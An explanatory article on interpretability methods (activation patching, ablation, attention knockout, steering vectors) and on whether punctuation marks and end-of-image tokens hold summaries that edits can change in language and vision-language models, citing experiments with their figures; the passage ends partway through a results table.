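# Editing what a model perceives by changing a single summary token

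## What does it mean to edit a model's perception at one position?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's large language models and many image-processing systems. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or small squares of a picture. For each token, the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer before producing an output. Some vectors come to hold information about much more than their own token. For example, the vector at a full stop may carry the mood of the sentence before it. A researcher can overwrite that vector partway through a run, without changing the text, and check whether the model continues as though the sentence had been different.

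"Perception" in this context means the information about the input that later computation draws on. It implies nothing about experience.

### How information gets from one token to another

The model begins by looking up a starting vector for each token. A stack of layers then revises all the vectors (the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, has 48 layers). In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to what was already there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

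$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the MLP.

The running total $x_i$ is the token's *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers communicate by adding to it and reading from it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information in different directions of the same vector. Overwriting the whole vector at a comma therefore replaces everything stored there, including information the editor didn't intend to change.

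Attention does its work through many parallel units called heads. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens it may read, and the weights add up to 1. It then takes a weighted sum of those tokens' vectors, after a linear transformation. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output for token $i$ is

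$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

with $a_{i,j}$ the weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$, and $W_{OV}$ a matrix that determines what the head copies. The weights depend on the vectors themselves, so changing a vector can change how much attention it receives as well as what a reader finds there.

The condition $j \le i$ under the sum matters most for this subject. It represents the mask that a language model applies when it generates text from left to right, which lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, as Geva and colleagues point out. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score, called a *logit*, for each word in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

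### Where a summary can form

In the sentence "The food was cold and the waiter was rude," the vector at "food" cannot contain anything about the waiter, who is mentioned later. The vector at "rude" can draw on every word, but the full stop is the first position where the vector can also reflect that the sentence has ended. The full stop also has little meaning of its own. A token that marks a boundary in this way is a *delimiter token*. Other delimiters include commas, newlines and the *end-of-image token*, [EOI], which many vision-language models place between an image and the text that follows.

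The mask allows a summary to form at the delimiter but doesn't guarantee one. Later tokens can still read the original words directly, and training might lead them to rely on the summary, the original words, or both. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) found that models stored sentiment at commas and went on to use it. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) found that some vision-language models relied heavily on [EOI] and others hardly at all.

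The last token of a prompt is another natural *summary position* because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, it is the only position with access to the entire input under the mask. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) calls the vector there the only state from which the model can produce the next token. That is strictly true only after the last layer. In the middle of the model, the last token still has many attention layers ahead of it, each of which can add information from earlier positions. A vector copied from the last token at layer 10 may therefore lack information that would have been added at layer 20.

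Image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into vectors, usually have no such mask. They cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and every patch can attend to every other. No token has access to more of the image because of its place in the order, so designers add an extra one, the *class token*, whose final vector represents the whole image. *Thicker and Quicker* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the class token is one of 197 tokens.

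*Register tokens* are extra tokens that give an image encoder a place to store global information. The idea came from *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), in which Darcet and colleagues studied patches whose vectors had unusually large norms (lengths). They trained a simple classifier to name an image's class from a single patch vector, and found that high-norm vectors carried more information about the whole image than ordinary ones. They concluded that large, well-trained encoders reuse redundant patches as storage, losing the local detail those patches should hold. To prevent this, they added a few blank, learnable tokens for the encoder to use instead. Later work reviewed in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) adds registers after training, by moving the activity of a few neurons responsible for the high norms into an extra token.

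The usual design discards the registers after the final layer and keeps only the class token and patches, so editing a register can affect the output only if other tokens attend to it in a later layer. Editing the class token's final vector changes the image representation directly.

### The tools

*Activation patching* replaces an internal vector in one run of a model with the vector from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An experimenter chooses two similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal vectors. Next, the experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum prompt but substitutes the saved vector at a chosen layer and position, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for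 "Rome", the saved vector carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

The experiment can detect only information that differs between the two prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the language of the text, because the landmark is the same in both. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this method to cruder deletions because it controls for everything the two prompts share.

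*Patching along one direction* replaces only part of the vector. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 that supposedly encodes sentiment, the edited vector is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{base}} + \big((x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})\cdot d\big)\, d .$$

Everything at right angles to $d$ stays as it was. This is often an improvement on swapping the whole vector, but it can open a pathway that the network wasn't using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a very small network. One unit varies with the input but connects to nothing. Another connects to the output but is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary with the input. Swapping both units between two inputs doesn't change the output, because only the unconnected unit differs. But patching along the diagonal between the two units, using the formula above, adds half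 of the first unit's difference to the second, which changes the output.

The trap also occurs in a real model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares figures from Makelov and colleagues' experiment on a name-completion task. Patching one misleading direction in an MLP's output cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire output scored −8% on the same measure. When a part has a far larger effect than the whole, the effect may be spurious, but the mismatch doesn't prove it, and other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

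*Ablation* removes information without replacing it with information from another prompt. Zero ablation sets the vector to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Directional ablation removes only the component along one direction. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because an all-zero vector has no special meaning in the network and may disrupt it for unrelated reasons.

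*Attention knockout* stops chosen tokens from reading certain other tokens, without replacing any vectors. Geva and colleagues introduced a version that sets the relevant entries of the attention mask to minus infinity over a range of layers. The chosen tokens then give the blocked tokens a weight of exactly zero, and softmax shares the lost weight among the remaining tokens. Knockout shows where information travels, while patching is better suited to showing what a position holds.

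A *steering vector* is a fixed vector $v$ that the experimenter adds to the residual stream:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha v .$$

Researchers often compute $v$ as the difference between the average vectors of two contrasting groups of examples, such as positive and negative reviews. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the method does not limit $\alpha v$ to the range of changes that real inputs would cause. The same $v$ can be used on any prompt, which makes it practical, though *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that its effect depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows. A *function vector* is a steering vector that researchers build from the outputs of selected attention heads at the last prompt token to try to capture a task such as translation.

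### Necessity, sufficiency and how to measure an effect

A position is *necessary* for a behaviour if disrupting it breaks the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if putting the right vector there produces the behaviour while the rest of the run comes from a different input. Neither implies the other, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If the output needs only A or B, restoring either one is enough, and damaging only one has no effect. A comma that duplicates information already in the words fits the "or" case, so the model may do fine if the comma is ablated, even though it was using the comma before.

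When an experimenter disables one component of a real network, other components sometimes take over part of its function, so an ablation can understate how much the component contributed in the intact model.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use two blunter tests. To test necessity, they zero the vectors at punctuation marks at a given layer and keep the rest. To test sufficiency, they keep the punctuation vectors and zero everything else at that layer. The sufficiency test is harder to pass than a patch in one way, because the punctuation has to supply everything the question needs, but easier in another, because no conflicting words remain for later layers to read. A full stop could therefore pass this test and still be overridden by the original sentence when both are present.

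Most experiments on two competing answers report the *logit difference*, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. In one of Tigges and colleagues' tasks, about characters on their way to a party, it is the logit for "excited" minus the logit for "nervous". Components add to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of its final state, so a given addition changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the starting point. The change in probability does depend on the starting point. Adding 2 to one logit raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 0.1% only to about 0.7%.

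A known weakness of the logit difference is that it rises whether the right answer's score goes up or the wrong answer's score goes down. An edit that merely damages the model can therefore raise it by lowering the score of a wrong answer that had been the favourite. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate scores as well. Another safeguard is to compare whole output distributions. For each possible next token, Serra and colleagues take the smaller of its probabilities in the patched run and the target run, then add these values up. The sum is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, serves a similar purpose.

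The controls matter as much as the measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends patching in unrelated vectors and testing on prompts that were not used in the original search. If unrelated vectors patched in at the comma also make the model answer "nervous", the sentiment stored there did not cause the answer.

### Changed input or changed answer

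Suppose an edit at a full stop makes a model answer "blue" where it would have answered "red". This may be a *perception edit*, meaning that later computation proceeds as it would from an input with a blue object. Or it may be an *answer bias*, which makes the word "blue" more likely regardless of the object. Both produce the same answer to this question, and even a larger logit difference wouldn't distinguish them.

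We can distinguish a perception edit from one that merely favours a particular answer by changing what the model has to do next. Suppose the prompt is "Yellow paint goes into the tin. The tin already holds red paint," followed by a question about the resulting colour. An edit at the second full stop changes the colour of the paint already in the tin from red to blue. If this is a perception edit, the model should answer "green". If the first sentence says red instead of yellow and the edit stays the same, the answer should become "purple". An edit that merely favours "blue" produces "blue" both times, and one that favours "green" gives the wrong answer when the added paint is red.

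Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, based their tests on this logic, using a task whose rules determine the correct continuation for every state. They distinguish three levels of evidence. An edit at the very end of the network can show a direct effect on the output. If an earlier edit changes behaviour, later computation responds to it, which they call downstream control. To claim that the edit changed a state, the experimenter must write in a new value, vary the next operation, and find that the results follow the task's rules.

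Shih and colleagues add a control against copying. In the paint example, the colour to be added comes first, so the second full stop might already hold the finished mixture. A vector taken from a prompt about blue paint with red added could therefore carry "purple". They insert this vector into a prompt where yellow is added. If the model answers "green", it used the blue, whereas "purple" means it copied the mixture. They found edits that pass both tests in models they had trained on such a task. The function vectors they examined also changed answers, but only when the vectors were tens of times larger than the difference between the corresponding natural states.

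For ordinary text, follow-up questions are a looser test. Chauhan and colleagues replace the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then ask whether Ben is purple. A single yes proves little, because an edit that made the model favour "True" would also produce it. An edit would be much less likely to pass by accident if the questions had different right answers, including some that should not change.

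Many edits will influence later computation in a task-related way without acting as a substitute input. "Downstream control" describes these intermediate cases better than either extreme.

### An invented example of weighted reading

The numbers here are made up to show why the same edit can succeed in one model and fail in another. A later token has to judge the sentiment of a phrase. It has one attention head, which puts weight $w$ on a comma and weight $1-w$ on the original words. The comma and the words all hold the value +1, for positive. The head's reading is

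$$r = w \times \text{comma} + (1-w) \times \text{words},$$

which equals +1 before any edit. With $w = 0.6$, setting the comma to −1 gives $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 1 = -0.2$. The reading flips to negative, though only just. With $w = 0.1$ the same edit gives $-0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8$, hardly a change.

| Intervention | Comma weight 0.6 | Comma weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Set comma to −1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
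| Set comma to 0 (zero ablation) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Block attention to comma (knockout) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Set comma to −10 | −5.6 | −0.1 |

Knockout has no effect in either column, because the head moves its weight to the words, which give the same reading as the comma. The comma is unnecessary by that test, yet overwriting it in the left-hand column is sufficient to flip the reading. In the bottom row, a comma with a tenth of the weight can still flip the result if the edit is ten times larger than any value the model would produce there itself. If a paper reports successful steering with an edit that large, it has shown that the comma can be used to control the reading, but this is poor evidence that the model relies on commas.

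A real transformer has many heads, and each has its own weights, so $w$ is not one number. The weights may also shift when the comma's vector changes. In one of their comma experiments, Tigges and colleagues froze the attention pattern so that the model could not stop attending to the altered commas.

Real models also have many layers, and the source words stay available in all of them. If a later layer reads the words again and adds +1, the −0.2 in the example becomes +0.8 and the flip is gone. An early edit to the comma can also be undone, because the comma's own attention may pick up the positive sentiment from the words again before any other token reads it. An edit made too late fails because the tokens that use the comma have already read the original.

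## Do punctuation marks carry a usable summary of the text before them?

An edit at a comma can work only if the comma's vector holds information about the earlier words and later tokens read it from there. Researchers have found both in several language models, mostly small ones. The size of the effect varies considerably between models, and sometimes between two kinds of sentence in the same model.

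### What the vector contains

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much earlier text they could reconstruct from a single token. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one vector, $e_i$, and trained a copy of the model to write out the preceding words from it. The score for token $i$ is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i),$$

so a low score means a good reconstruction. On passages from Wikipedia, punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, while nouns were among the worst. The pattern held in every model they examined from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

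This doesn't show that the original model uses the information. The trained copy may have learned to extract details that later tokens wouldn't normally use. The method also pools all the layers, so it doesn't show where to edit.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted the punctuation from benchmark questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens. But deleting punctuation also makes the text harder to parse, so the lost summaries may account for only part of the drop.

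A punctuation mark's summary of the text before it may be incomplete. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares sentences by their internal vectors. In informal trials, the last token alone gave a weaker signal than several tokens averaged or joined. Other work, such as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), tries to rewrite individual words inside the vector at a full stop.

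### Sentiment at commas

Tigges and colleagues first noticed a summary in GPT-2 Small, using template film reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", each followed by "Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads at the last token read "horrible" and "hated" directly. Two other heads had already copied the sentiment to the second "movie", a noun rather than a punctuation mark, and a later head read it from there.

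Commas became important in a harder task, which needed the larger Pythia 2.8B. Each story describes two characters with opposite tastes. In one, "Carl hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", whereas Jack loves parties and joins them. Both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The model should prefer "excited" to "nervous". It can't succeed by judging the overall mood, because every story includes both attitudes to parties.

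Several of the heads that mattered most for the answer attended mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties". They passed information from it to the second "Jack" and to "feels", where later heads read it. The comma-reading heads that Tigges and colleagues identified were in layers 12, 14 and 20, so an edit to the comma after layer 20 would be too late to affect any of them.

To measure how much the commas contributed, they patched in activity from a story with the tastes reversed:

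| What they replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma, with the comma kept as it was | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The researchers had to hold the commas fixed in the second test because otherwise the commas would have picked up the reversed sentiment from the words. The commas mattered about as much as the words, even though the words include "loves" and "hates".

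In all three tests, Tigges and colleagues froze the attention weights from the original run, so attention couldn't shift away from the altered commas. They changed only the value vectors, the content that attention heads copy from each token.

An ordinary edit to the residual stream can also change the attention weights. In the invented weighted-reading example, setting a comma with weight 0.6 to −1 turned the reading negative. If the edit also lowered the comma's weight to 0.2, the reading would be $0.2 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.6$, and the sentiment would stay positive. The weight could also rise, which would strengthen the edit. The −37% therefore measures what the commas contribute under the model's usual attention, and an ordinary edit could have a larger or smaller effect. The −37% also comes from changing two commas, one for each character.

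### Distance from the question

Tigges and colleagues then put irrelevant text between the characters' tastes and the end of the story. For example, they followed "John loves parties." with a remark about John's red hat. They compared the effect of patching the full stops after the sentences about tastes with the effect of patching the words before those full stops.

| Irrelevant tokens added | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of words |
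|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no extra tokens, the full stops had less than a third of the words' effect. With 22 extra tokens, about one long sentence, they had 15% more effect than the words. An edit at a full stop might therefore work better when the question comes later, which would help with editing long documents. But the ratio would also rise if the words mattered less and the full stops mattered no more than before. And a result from 22 extra tokens is weak evidence about a document of 100,000 tokens.

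### Real film reviews

Template stories are easy to summarise because the relevant phrase always ends at the same place. To test less regular text, Tigges and colleagues used one-sentence reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy by 38 points, to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Removing random directions from all tokens changed the results by less than 1%, so the drop in accuracy wasn't simply due to disturbing the model. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and Geiger, 2024), the published version of the work, describes the comma effect as close to half of the total.

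The share looks smaller when measured by logit difference. Removing the direction everywhere cut the logit difference by 71%, and removing it at commas cut it by 18%, about a quarter as much. Accuracy can fall a long way after a modest change in logit difference if the model only narrowly favoured the right answer in many reviews. A quarter is therefore probably the better guide, for someone planning an edit, to how much of the sentiment signal passes through commas.

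When Tigges and colleagues replaced the entire vector at each comma with an average comma vector, the logit difference fell by 17% and accuracy by 19 points. Removing just one direction did almost the same damage. Nearly everything this task needed from the commas may lie along that direction, so an editor could leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

Finding a direction that works beyond the training examples is harder. In a separate experiment on Pythia 1.4B, researchers searched for the direction along which swapping sentiment most changed the model's answer. It flipped 100% of the template reviews, including ones with adjectives absent from the search, but 53.5% of 460 pairs of real review phrases. A simpler direction, the difference between the average positive and negative vectors, flipped 81.8% of the template reviews and 17.4% of the real pairs.

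Using three directions instead of one reduced the edit's success rate on real reviews to 39.4%, which suggests that the search had overfitted to the templates. Even the 53.5% is somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best layer and the edit wasn't confined to commas, so it covered more of the review than a punctuation edit would.

### True and false statements

Sentiment comes partly from individual words, whereas truth usually depends on how a sentence combines them. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:". They then replaced vectors, one token and layer at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto.

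In the 13-billion-parameter model, patches moved the answer towards "TRUE" at three places: the city's name, the statement's last word and full stop, and the end of the prompt, where the vector already encoded the answer. Changing a single vector at the last word or full stop could affect the verdict, even though "Chicago" was still in the text and its vectors were untouched.

Marks and Tegmark next tried a reusable edit. They computed the difference between the average vectors of true and false statements about one topic. Then they added it to the vectors at the end of false statements about another topic, the meanings of Spanish words, and subtracted it for true ones. To score the first case, they used

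$$\frac{D_{\text{edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}},$$

where $D$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". A score of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that the model treated false statements like genuine true ones. The reverse case works the same way.

| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
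|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City locations and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction found from statements about cities could almost completely reverse verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. But the effect depended unpredictably on the choice of examples. Adding negated sentences to the city data helped, while adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" data sharply lowered the 13B model's scores.

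The method used to find a direction also mattered, because a direction that detects a property well can still be poor for changing it. Using the same city statements, Marks and Tegmark trained a logistic regression classifier, which learns a direction that separates true from false. It recognised true Spanish statements about as well as the difference of averages did. But when used as an edit in the 13B model, its direction scored 0.13 and 0.19, compared with 0.77 and 0.90 for the difference of averages.

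The last row of the table casts some doubt on the claim that the edit changes truth. The direction in that row came from text with no factual content, sorted only by whether its final token was likely, yet it still achieved 0.70 in one column. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so part of the effect may have come from making the sentence seem more plausible. The test also used the same two answer labels each time, so the edit may merely favour the word "TRUE". A reversed question, such as whether the statement is false, would help to rule this out.

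The 7B and 13B models both gathered information at the full stop. The 70B model did so for city statements but not for Spanish translations. Adding the city-based direction still changed its answers about those translations, as the table shows. The edit covered the last word as well as the full stop, and the last word may have caused most of the change. Or the full stop may be able to influence the answer even when the model doesn't normally keep the relevant information there.

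### Three models with different habits

Chauhan and colleagues found an even larger difference between model families when they tested GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B on logic puzzles. A typical puzzle states that Harry is tall and that tall people are round, then asks whether Harry is round. The answer is true, false or unknown. An earlier study by Chauhan and Geiger, *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, found that GPT-2 gathers facts and rules at full stops.

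The table gives the results of the zeroing tests and the full-stop swap described earlier.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was necessary and sufficient | Success of the full-stop swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5 of 12 | Highest at layer 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 1 of 24 | About 60% at layer 4, about 20% elsewhere |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | Negligible |

In the GPT-2 result, "punctuation" includes the question mark, which comes at the end of the question, so its vector can draw on the entire puzzle. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the marks separately, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. The full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4 but not sufficient there. Much of the headline result is therefore about a token near the end of the prompt, which makes it weaker evidence than it sounds that full stops in the middle of a text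 hold sentence summaries.

The swap is better evidence because it puts specific new information into one vector. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the words of the first sentence worked well in early layers but became much less effective around layer 4, where swapping the full stop worked best. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the words to the full stop at this stage. In DeepSeek, the full-stop swap worked well in only one layer, so an edit just before or after it would mostly fail.

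The zeroing and swapping tests also disagree. In DeepSeek, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient under zeroing only in the first layer, while swapping had its largest effect three or four layers later. An odd result in GPT-2 is one reason to be cautious about zeroing. With the full stops zeroed at layer 4, the model answered well when the question mark was the only token left intact, but restoring more of the other words made it less accurate.

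Restoring the words hurt, which suggests that the full stops did not simply hold missing facts. Chauhan and colleagues propose that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. The all-zero vectors may also cause part of the damage, because they stay in the sequence and later tokens can still attend to them.

Training may explain some of the differences between the models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in the published *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, report that all three models performed near chance before fine-tuning. Afterwards, GPT-2 and Gemma reached 96% accuracy and DeepSeek reached 93%. They retrained all of GPT-2's weights, but for the other two models they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning could therefore alter GPT-2 more extensively to fit the puzzles, which were made of short sentences,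 and its reliance on punctuation could come partly from that training.

Another explanation, which Chauhan and colleagues call speculative, is that models with short context windows may need to compress text earlier. GPT-2 does have the shortest window, at about 1,000 tokens. But their comparison lists 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma, so window size would predict a weaker effect in DeepSeek than in Gemma, and they found the reverse. They also mention that Gemma was trained by distillation, which means it learned to imitate another model. The three models differ in so many ways that the experiment can't separate these causes.

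### Larger models

Evidence from 2026 extends to much larger models, but most of it is indirect. Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, added an artificial marker after each sentence in the worked examples of a prompt. On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, this raised accuracy by 12.5 points for Qwen2 7B, 1.6 for Qwen2.5 72B and 4.0 for DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 600 billion parameters. Using an extra full stop or newline as the marker gave inconsistent results. Large models can evidently benefit from clearer sentence boundaries, but the study changed only the text and did not edit any vectors. The benefit might come from extra computation at the added tokens, or from a more regular format.

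Direct patching has given less encouraging results at other boundaries and on other tasks. In rhyming verse, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found no clear effect from patching the newline in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which OLMo 2 13B reads "the actor will see the student" and must complete a passive version with "actor". Replacing the vector at "actor" with the one for "linguist" from another run worked in early layers. In later layers, patching worked at the final token instead.

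That pattern gives no sign that the full stop between the two sentences was an important stopping point. This may be because the final token can retrieve the actor's name directly as one word, whereas judging whether a statement is true requires the model to combine several words. A full stop is more likely to be worth editing when the later question depends on the whole sentence.

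## Can one token after an image change what the model reports seeing?

The token right after an image is a good candidate for editing because questions about a picture often depend on the picture as a whole. In Chameleon, a family of models from Meta, an image takes up 1,024 tokens, followed by an end-of-image token, [EOI]. Serra and colleagues replaced the [EOI] vector at one layer with the vector from a photograph of a different animal. In about 90% of cases, Chameleon then gave the new animal a higher probability than the one in the picture. The same swap never had that effect in LLaVA, an open model that reads images but can't generate them.

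### The models

A *native multimodal model* learns from images and text together from the start of training and can generate both. Chameleon and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Emu3 are examples. The other models in the comparison began as language models that their developers later adapted to take images.

| Model | Starting point | Image encoder | Generates images? |
|---|---|---|---|
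| Chameleon 7B and 34B | From scratch | VQ-GAN | Yes |
| Emu3 8B | From scratch | VQ-GAN | Yes |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2 7B | SigLIP | No |
| Pixtral 12B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Pixtral-ViT | No |
| Janus 1.3B | DeepSeek-LLM 1.3B | SigLIP for reading images, another for generating them | Yes |
| VILA-U 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | RQ-VAE with SigLIP | Yes |

The encoders give the language model different kinds of information. A VQ-GAN replaces each small region of a picture with the closest entry in a fixed list of visual codes. It learns those codes by reconstructing pictures, so they mostly describe appearance. SigLIP learns by matching pictures with captions, so its vectors contain some information about what a picture shows before the language model processes them.

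Emu3's developers released one version for generating images and another for answering questions about them. Serra and colleagues wanted a single model that did both, so they fine-tuned the image-generating version. They used 150,000 examples of instructions about images, plus 37,500 examples from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and MS-COCO, a set of photographs with captions. Both datasets also appear among their tests. The Emu3 results therefore describe this custom version, and some of its behaviour could come from the extra training, which Chameleon did not need.

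### Images and text in separate regions

The researchers first checked whether image vectors and text vectors resemble each other inside each model. They took 10,000 captioned photographs from the Flickr30k dataset and ran each image and its caption in both orders. They saved the vector of a random text token when the image came first, and of a random image token when the text came first. They computed the cosine similarity between these two vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

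In Chameleon the median similarity stayed below 0.1 at every layer. In Emu3 it began at about 0.2 and fell towards 0, apart from a small rise in the last layer. In LLaVA it also began at about 0.2 but rose to 0.5. When the researchers grouped the vectors into clusters, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only image vectors or only text vectors. In LLaVA, Janus and Pixtral, the clusters became mixed in later layers.

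This separation raises the question of how a text token gets information about the image. An attention head applies a linear transformation to whatever it copies, so it can in principle translate image vectors into text vectors at any of the 1,024 image positions. The separation therefore doesn't imply that the information must pass through one token.

### Where the text looks, and what it finds there

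To find candidates for the crossing point, Serra and colleagues measured how text tokens distribute their attention over the image. They used photographs of 100 kinds of animal from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with 100 photographs of each. After each photograph came the words "This animal is a". The attention share of position $j$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$f_j^{\ell} = \frac{1}{C\,|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\ \sum_{i > N} A_{i,j}^{\ell,h},$$

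where $N$ is the position of [EOI], $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of attention heads, and $A_{i,j}^{\ell,h}$ is the weight that text token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$. The constant $C$ makes the shares add up to 1 across the image tokens and [EOI].

In Chameleon 7B, [EOI] received more than 40% of this attention in layers 2 to 6, 8% to 12% in the middle layers, and over 37% in the final two. The 32nd image token received more than 60% between layers 8 and 11, and the last image token received 66% to 86% in many of the later layers. Someone choosing which token to edit by attention alone might well have picked one of those two image tokens.

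But neither of them turned out to hold much information about the animal. The researchers tested for this with *neighbourhood overlap*. They took the vectors at one position and layer for all $n$ photographs, found the $k = 30$ nearest neighbours of each vector, and counted how many of those neighbours came from photographs of the same kind of animal:

$$\chi^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}^{\ell}(i)} S_{ij}.$$

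Here $\mathcal{N}^{\ell}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of photograph $i$, and $S_{ij}$ is 1 if photographs $i$ and $j$ show the same kind of animal and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.4 means that, on average, 12 of the 30 neighbours match. With 100 equally common kinds of animal, randomly chosen neighbours would score about 0.01.

In Chameleon 7B, the overlap for [EOI] was near 0 in the first five layers and above 0.4 from layer 9 onwards. It stayed near 0 in all layers for the 32nd image token and the last image token, even though both received a lot of attention. The other image tokens reached about 0.2 at layer 8 and fell below 0.1 from layer 15. [EOI] also had the highest overlap in Chameleon 34B (above 0.4 after layer 16) and Emu3 (above 0.3 after layer 10). The pattern was reversed in LLaVA, where ordinary image tokens stayed above 0.4 while [EOI] started at about 0.2 and dropped below 0.1.

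Neighbourhood overlap with animal labels can't detect everything an image token might hold. A token could record that a patch is orange, or that something stands at the left edge, and still score close to 0. The researchers ran a somewhat broader test with MS-COCO, checking whether photographs with similar [EOI] vectors had similar captions, as judged by a separate text model. The results closely matched those from ImageNet, so [EOI] in the native models seems to reflect the general content of a scene. This test can still miss small details, since two photographs of dogs on beaches would probably count as neighbours even if one dog wore a red collar and the other a blue one.

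### Blocking the route

Serra and colleagues used attention knockout to test whether the models rely on [EOI]. In one condition, they stopped text tokens from attending to [EOI]. In the other, they stopped text tokens from attending to any of the image tokens but left attention to [EOI] intact. They ran 2,000 examples from each dataset.

| Model | What text tokens cannot read | ImageNet | Flickr30k | MS-COCO | VQAv2 |
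|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B | Nothing blocked | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| | [EOI] | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| | Image tokens | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
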